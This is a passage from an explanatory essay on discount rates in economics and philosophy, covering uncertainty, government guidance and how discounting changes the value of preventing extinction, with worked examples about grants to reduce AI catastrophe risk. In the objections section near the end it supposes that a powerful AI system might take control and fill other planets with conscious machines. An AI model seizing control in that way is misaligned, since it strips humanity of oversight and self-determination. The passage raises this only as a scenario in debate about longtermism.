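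The philosophers' figures are less reliable, because some questions had as few as ten answers. Nearly half of those who replied gave no numbers, and many objected to the utilitarian framework behind the questions, so the averages may leave out the people who disagree most. The economists' agreement on the total also hides disagreement about method. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied only on ethics. But 80% thought both mattered, which is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's view that market data alone determine the rate.

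Only about a fifth of the economists recommended the rate that the Ramsey equation gives from their own inputs. Across all the economists, the equation's rate averaged 3.48%, about 1.2 percentage points above the average recommendation. Those who mentioned uncertainty in their comments recommended rates 0.69 points lower than the others did. They had reason to, because the simple Ramsey equation treats future growth as known.

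### When the rate is uncertain

If growth varies randomly from year to year, and one year's growth says nothing about the next, the equation gains a third term:

r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

Here g is expected growth, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The new term is negative because an extra unit of consumption helps most if growth turns out badly, so uncertainty is a reason to save more. With η at 2 and σ at 2%, the rate falls by only 0.12 percentage points, but Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by about one point for the world as a whole. The reduction is the same at every time horizon.

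Weitzman's 1998 argument is about persistent uncertainty over the discount rate. Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 7% forever, with equal odds. Weitzman averages the two discount factors for each date, then finds the effective discount rate, the constant rate that would give the same present value. After a century, the discount factor is 0.368 at 1% and 0.0009 at 7%. Their average is 0.184, which corresponds to an effective rate of 1.7% a year. The 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate moves towards 1% as the horizon lengthens.

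In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values gives the opposite result. A pound invested for a century grows to £2.72 at 1% and to £1,097 at 7%. The average is £550, which corresponds to 6.3% a year.

| Years ahead | Effective rate, averaging discount factors | Effective rate, averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 6.7% |

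A benefit of £1 million a century from now is worth about £184,000 today by Weitzman's method and about £1,800 by Gollier's. Economists called this conflict the Gollier–Weitzman puzzle. Neither man had at first derived his method from a theory of rational choice.

Expected utility theory supplies a way to test the two methods. Let m₀ be the value of one more unit of consumption now, and mₜ its value at time t, both of which may be uncertain. A project that costs B₀ now and yields Bₜ later raises expected value if

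Bₜ · E[mₜ] > B₀ · E[m₀]

where E stands for the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Weitzman's method requires Bₜ · E[mₜ/m₀] > B₀, and Gollier's requires Bₜ > B₀ · E[m₀/mₜ]. In general, an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages, so neither method is always right. Weitzman's is right when m₀ is known, and Gollier's is right when mₜ is known.

If the uncertainty is about growth, it is more natural to treat m₀ as known, because people know roughly how rich they are today. With δ at zero and η at 2, growth of 0.5% a year gives a discount rate of 1%, and growth of 3.5% gives 7%. After a century, people would be either 1.6 times or 33 times as rich as now. An extra unit would be nearly worthless to them in the fast-growth case, so most of the expected benefit comes from the slow-growth case. Gollier's average depends mostly on the fast-growth case, where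 only an enormous future gain would make up for a small sacrifice today.

One complication is that if people learned that capital would earn 7%, they might change how much they consume today, so m₀ would vary too. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, but continuing disagreement about why and under exactly what conditions. Freeman and Groom found support for only a mild version of that conclusion in British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to make the rate fall much at longer horizons. Only uncertainty about whether the economy might settle into a long period of slower growth did so, lowering the risk-free rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

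Uncertainty also strengthens the case for a negative rate in climate policy, where many of the beneficiaries will be poor. Greaves, citing the economists Fleurbaey and Zuber, says the relevant comparison is then between the richest people who might pay and the poorest who might benefit.

Some economists doubt that anyone can assign a single probability to each growth path a century ahead. One alternative is to judge every policy by the least favourable probabilities consistent with the evidence. If the chance of slow growth could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, a planner following this rule would use 90%, because slow growth is the worse outcome whichever policy she chooses. Her effective rate over a century would be 1.1% instead of 1.7%.

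A falling rate can lead a government to reverse its own plans, as can Lloyd's weights on well-being, which level off over time. Suppose a project would cost £1 million in year 100 and pay £1.2 million in year 110. A planner using Weitzman's averages today would require a payment of at least £1.11 million, so she approves the project. If her successors restart the same schedule in year 100, they will require £1.43 million and cancel it. The reversal is less troubling if they cancel because growth has turned out to be fast, since they would then be responding to new information.

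### Uncertainty and disagreement about values

Future generations will be able to observe how fast the economy grew, but they won't be able to discover the right δ by observation. In 2017, Greaves knew of no detailed work that treated δ and η as uncertain in the way that growth is. Weitzman surveyed economists and averaged their answers without separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about ethics. Arrow and several colleagues wrote in 2014 that the two kinds of disagreement require different approaches, but they gave no argument for this and proposed no alternative.

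Applying expected value to ethical views brings the Gollier–Weitzman puzzle back in a harder form. Suppose a planner thinks δ is equally likely to be zero or 2%. If she assumes that well-being today matters equally on both views, well-being in a century gets 57% of today's weight on average, and the weight never falls below half. If she assumes instead that well-being in a century matters equally on both, the figure is 24%. When the uncertainty is about growth, people know their current wealth, and this favours one method of averaging. There is no corresponding fact about how much present well-being matters on one ethical view compared with another.

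The economists Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner proposed in 2014 to treat the choice of δ as a collective decision. They hold that many values of δ are legitimate and that economic analysis should not favour any one of them. A government should therefore combine people's differing rates as it would other conflicting preferences. In the simplest version, it adds up everyone's discounted value functions using fixed weights. With two equally weighted people whose rates are zero and 2%, the combined δ starts at 1%, falls to about 0.24% after a century, and then approaches zero.

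This gives the most patient person nearly all the influence over the distant future, however small her weight. The impatient person has little reason to complain, because he hardly cares about that period and has more influence over the near future in return. But someone still has to choose the weights, and a committee that started again each year would keep returning to 1%. Millner later modeled planners who are unsure of their ethical views and think they may change them (2020). In the model, these planners all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, though they disagree about nearer dates.

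### The rates governments use now

Britain has moved away from basing its discount rate on market returns. Until 2003, according to HM Treasury, the Green Book set its rate by what money would have earned if left in the private sector. It then adopted a welfare-based rate that falls as the time horizon lengthens. When ministers adopted the new 3% headline rate, they accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

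The United States has gone the other way. In February 2025 the government reinstated its 2003 guidance for regulators, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. This replaced the 2023 version, which had lowered the central rate from 3% to 2% and dropped a second rate of 7%, based on the return to capital. In April Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, made a similar change for federal spending programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* revoked the 2023 rules and restored those of 1992, which have a default rate of 7%.

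The table shows what a benefit of 1 million pounds or dollars due in a century is worth today at these rates, with annual compounding. The British rates apply to years 1–30, 31–75 and 76–125 in turn.

| Guidance | Rates | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| UK, before the 2026 change | 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% | 51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance projects | 1.5%, 1%, 0.75% | 339,000 |
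| US, 2023 guidance, central rate | 2% | 138,000 |
| US, 2003 guidance, lower rate | 3% | 52,000 |
| US, 2003 guidance, higher rate | 7% | 1,150 |

Social insurance projects are those that help most when society is doing badly, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate for them because an extra pound is worth most when people are poor.

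Greaves points out that schedules like the British one make Stern's 1.4% look less unusual. His critics often compared it with the rates of 4–6% that governments use for projects lasting up to 30 years. For later periods, the 2003 Green Book set rates as low as 1%, and the French government used 2% for effects more than 30 years away.

Freeman and Groom would stop using a schedule beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in its assumptions change the answer greatly. They recommend that analysts instead evaluate the effects on well-being directly. For any project that affects later generations, they also recommend reporting the undiscounted costs and benefits at each date, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately.

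## What does discounting do to the value of preventing extinction?

Freeman and Groom's schedule of discount rates ends after 125 years, and longtermism is mostly about what happens after that. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the stronger view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century onwards. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defended this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper that later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

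Their argument has two main premises. The expected number of future people is enormous, and well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. They call a δ of zero "near-essential" and say that even a modest positive rate would defeat the argument. In support they mention a nearly universal consensus among moral philosophers, and they refer readers to Greaves's survey for the arguments on both sides. (The philosophers who answered Nesje and colleagues' survey were less united than that.)

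Other longtermist texts use the survey in much the same way. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, include a δ of zero in what they call the longtermism paradigm, then list the survey among the literature on both sides and ask whether anything more can be said. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, cite it in a footnote but rely on an example in which you can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years. They think you clearly should save the two, but anyone with a δ above about 0.77% a year would have to save the one.

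The survey reviews the arguments about whether δ is zero but doesn't conclude that it is. A longtermist who cites it still has to argue for that claim.

### Why the usual discount rate does not apply

It would be a mistake to value the prevention of extinction by applying an economist's ordinary discount rate to future lives, because that rate includes the growth term, ηg. As Tarsney's example of early death showed, growth gives no reason to discount lives. Without that term, Stern's rate falls from 1.4% to 0.1%, and a life beginning in a century counts for about 90% as much as one beginning today, instead of about 25%.

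A second problem is that extinction determines whether future people exist at all. Population size, N(t), cancelled out of the Ramsey equation because the extra consumption went to people who would exist anyway. Greaves takes population as given throughout the survey. She notes that using the same value function to compare populations of different sizes would mean accepting total utilitarianism, on which a history is better if it contains more total well-being. Other views in population ethics rank such histories differently, and she leaves that dispute to other work.

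If one does accept total utilitarianism, the loss from extinction at time T is

∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, taken over all times after T

This formula depends on u, a person's total well-being, whereas the Ramsey equation depends only on how u changes with consumption. Adding a constant to u leaves the discount rate unchanged but can completely change the value of preventing extinction. With η at 2, for example, the standard utility function is u = −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Taken literally, this means every life is worse than no life at all, so extinction would be an improvement. To value extinction, an economist must therefore write u = k − 1/c and choose k so that u is zero for a life that is only just worth living.

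The equation also assumes a marginal project, and extinction is far from marginal. Expected value changes in proportion to probability, so the value of a small reduction in the *risk* of extinction is still just that reduction multiplied by the total loss from extinction. But one has to calculate that loss directly from the value function, using some δ and some view about the value of additional lives.

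### The AI example, with and without discounting

A calculation in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* shows how much depends on δ. Suppose 10 billion people live in each century and humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion. Suppose also that £1 billion of grants would cut by 0.001 percentage points the chance of an AI catastrophe that left humanity's future nearly worthless. The grants would be equivalent to saving a billion lives, or 10,000 lives for each £10,000. The best short-term charities save about four lives for the same money.

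The original example has no discounting. To add it, we can assume that the 10¹⁴ lives are spread evenly over a million years, so that 100 million begin each year, and that each life is discounted according to the date it begins. We also assume that the catastrophe would happen immediately and that a new life is worth as much as a life saved, and we leave out people already alive. The discounted number of future lives is then 100 million divided by δ.

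| δ (% a year) | Future lives, after discounting | Equivalent lives saved per £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 trillion | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 billion | 10 |
| 0.25 | 40 billion | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 billion | 2 |
| 1 | 10 billion | 1 |

The grants and the short-term charity do equally well at a δ of 0.25%. The median economist in Drupp and colleagues' survey chose 0.5%, at which the charity does twice as well as the grants. The median philosopher chose zero, at which the grants do 2,500 times as well as the charity.

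At any of these positive rates, the great length of the future stops mattering. At 0.1%, a population of this size that lasts a billion years is worth no more than one that lasts a million, because nearly all the discounted value lies in the first few thousand years. So the timing of the lives matters as well as their number. If all 10¹⁴ expected lives came from the 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years, and humanity otherwise died out at once, £10,000 would save the equivalent of only 0.01 lives at a δ of 0.1%.

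Fast enough population growth can offset discounting. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a civilisation spread across the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives a century. If there is a 1% chance that humanity reaches this size in 1,000 years and stays there, £10,000 is worth about 450 lives even at a δ of 1%. If the expansion takes 10,000 years, the extra lives add practically nothing. So their remark that a modest δ defeats the argument is right for a future on Earth or for slow expansion into space, but not for every future they consider.

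It also assumes a constant δ. On Lloyd's view, the weight on future people levels off above zero. If it never fell below 1%, the grants would save the equivalent of at least 100 lives per £10,000, and a minimum weight of 0.04% would match the charity. A planner who is unsure about δ and gives a 1% probability to its being zero would also get at least 100 lives, if the weights are averaged as Weitzman averaged discount factors. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, say that arguments from partiality and from uncertainty about the discount rate support only rates too low to threaten longtermism. That is plausible for weights that level off, but a constant rate of 0.25% is low by economists' standards and still removes the grants' advantage in this example.

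The other weak point is the 0.001%, which Greaves and MacAskill get by assuming that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates. If both figures were 0.001%, each $100 would save the equivalent of 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 for malaria bednets. They think it would be unreasonable to set both figures that low, but accept that this is contentious.

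With 10¹⁴ future lives and no discounting, their other proposals for new spending do worse than bednets. Preparing for pandemics saves the equivalent of 0.02 lives per $100, and finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. Both do much better than bednets if the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, their main estimate, which depends on space settlement or conscious AI. They made these calculations when very little money was going to such work, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on that work. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

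### Discounting for the risk of extinction

Stern's 0.1% is an extinction hazard, the yearly probability that humanity dies out from causes other than climate change. It has the same effect on the calculation as a time preference of 0.1%, but it doesn't treat later lives as less important. If the hazard stays constant, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century and an expected future of 1,000 years. A life that would begin in 1,000 years counts for 37% as much as one today only because there is a 37% chance that humanity will still exist then.

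Someone who sets δ at zero should therefore still allow for the hazard, but only once. The figure of 10¹⁴ lives is already an expected number, so multiplying it by a chance of survival would count the risk twice. That figure is also incompatible with a constant hazard of 0.1%, which would give an expected 10¹¹ future lives. At that hazard, and with no time preference, £10,000 spent on the AI grants would be worth ten lives.

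Stern's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year may not last. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on how long our species has already survived, that humanity would have an expected future of at least 87,000 years if it faced only natural risks. That corresponds to a hazard of at most about 0.001% a year, so nearly all of Stern's 0.1% would have to come from dangers that people create and may learn to control.

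The value of reducing the hazard depends on how long the reduction lasts and on what happens to the hazard afterwards.

| Yearly hazard | Expected future | Gain from removing this year's risk | Gain from halving the hazard for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% forever | 100 years | 1 year | 100 years |
| 0.1% forever | 1,000 years | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 0.1% for a century, then 0.0001% | 905,000 years | about 900 years | about 1 million years |

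When the hazard is constant, removing one year's risk always adds one year to the expected future. A higher hazard means more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. At 10 billion lives a century, that year is worth 100 million lives, a large number but far below 10¹⁴. The last row assumes what philosophers call the time of perils, a dangerous period followed by a very safe one. Schmidt and Barrett say that anyone who wants to influence the very distant future by preventing extinction arguably has to believe in something like this.

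They describe a more modest alternative called medium longtermism. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that the risk of extinction is high enough that we should mainly consider the next few thousand years. Better political institutions might help people over that period whether or not they reduce that risk, and the case for them needs fewer controversial assumptions.

Uncertainty about the hazard does not by itself justify the larger figures. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% a year forever or 0.0001% a year forever. Removing this year's risk would add one year to humanity's expected future in either case, so it adds one year overall. Multiplying the average hazard, about 0.5%, by the average expected future, about 500,000 years, gives 2,500 years instead. That is far too high because almost all the risk is in the case where humanity would soon die out anyway. The AI example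 also multiplies an average reduction in risk by an average future, which is correct only if a humanity that escaped the AI catastrophe could expect a future as long as that average.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the Earth's remaining billion habitable years do not show that the expected number of future people is very large. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson finds a reply by Chappell persuasive. Much of this disagreement is about facts, and no choice of δ would settle it.

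### Does a higher risk make prevention less attractive?

If the risk of extinction is a reason to discount the future, then learning that the risk is higher should make people discount more. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that this could discourage people from preventing extinction.

The model leaves out pure time preference to isolate the effect of mortality. In each period, humanity dies out with probability M. If it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever her age. A purely selfish person gives the next period a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), because she can enjoy it only if she survives both risks, and she has no reason to care which one might kill her.

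Someone who cares equally about her descendants can treat them as a replacement for herself. If b is the birth rate, the weight becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births replace deaths, this reduces to 1 − M, so only the risk of extinction matters, not individual mortality. A planner who cares about everyone reaches the same weight in the long run. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene", for which a child only partly replaces a parent because the child carries about half of each parent's genes. Individual death then still matters, but less than it does to a selfish person.

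The table shows the resulting discount rates for a constant population with an individual death rate of 2% a year. The figures are only illustrative. The middle row assumes that reproduction offsets half of individual mortality.

| Whose future counts | Discount rate when M is 0.1% | Discount rate when M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| A genetic lineage | 1.1% | 2.0% |
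| A family line or all of society | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The hazard adds about the same amount to every discount rate, so it makes the largest proportional difference for the people who care most about posterity, whose rates start lowest. For a planner, it cuts the value of a benefit 50 years away from 95% of what the benefit would be worth today to 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it, which could increase the danger further. They suggest that this helps to explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes, and they recommend binding international agreements to counteract it. The model uses the risk people believe they face, so a government that ignored the danger would not become more impatient because of it.

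They allow one exception: people may support a project if they believe it will lower the risk, which is the purpose of any project to prevent extinction. The model derives discount factors and doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on prevention, so the paradox is an inference from the model. The inference works well for projects whose benefits arrive slowly, such as improvements to schools, but less well for prevention, because removing one year's risk adds a year to the expected future whether the hazard is 0.1% or 1%.

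The paradox is more convincing when a project removes only part of a permanent risk. Permanently cutting the annual hazard by 0.05 percentage points adds 1,000 years to the expected future if the hazard starts at 0.1%, but only about five years if it starts at 1%. So if humanity faces many serious dangers, eliminating one of the smaller ones achieves little unless someone also deals with the rest.

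### Objections that do not depend on δ

Even if δ is zero, someone can deny that it is bad if future people never exist. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Assuming the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the AI grants would save 0.8 of them in expectation per £10,000, so the short-term charity would do five times as well. Some people give suffering more weight than happiness, or expect future lives to be bad on the whole, and either view can imply that extinction would be the lesser evil.

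Greaves and MacAskill reply that there are ways to affect the distant future other than preventing extinction. Some AI catastrophes would leave a huge population alive. A powerful AI system might take control and fill other planets with conscious machines, or a dictator might use AI to make his regime permanent. Improving such a future would make lives better without changing how many there are, and they think most plausible views in population ethics would count that as good. The exceptions are narrow views on which two outcomes with different people in them cannot be compared, which they reject as implausible.

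This reply preserves the case for longtermism on person-affecting views, but it requires a separate estimate, because the 0.001% covers every AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, including extinction itself. If only a tenth of the benefit came from cases with a large surviving population, the undiscounted figure would still be 1,000 lives per £10,000. Many of those lives might belong to machines, so the argument also depends on whether machines can be conscious. Like the argument about extinction, it requires δ to be close to zero, since these lives are in the same distant future.

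Another worry is that the effects of present actions fade. If a policy's expected effect shrinks by 1% a year, its value falls just as it would with a δ of 1%. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade in this way. They focus instead on "persistent states", which tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again.

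They also consider how badly someone in the Middle Ages might have misjudged the long term. She would probably not have thought of advancing science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. They answer that it is still rational to act on one's best estimates, and that their argument needs only one option with large expected benefits. They are less sure about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which they say may be essential to their case.

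Finally, someone might agree that preventing extinction would do the most good but deny that anyone has a duty to do it, as Cowen and Parfit's reply to Arrow allows. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* answers with the example of a child at a shallow pond. You may refuse to ruin your clothes to fetch her football, but you have a duty to wade in if she is drowning. The general principle is that you have a duty to choose the best action when it is *much* better than the alternatives and requires little more sacrifice. With δ at zero, the AI grants do 2,500 times as much good as the short-term charity, so the principle clearly applies. With δ at 0.1%, they do only 2.5 times as much, and it is far less clear that anyone has a duty to choose them.
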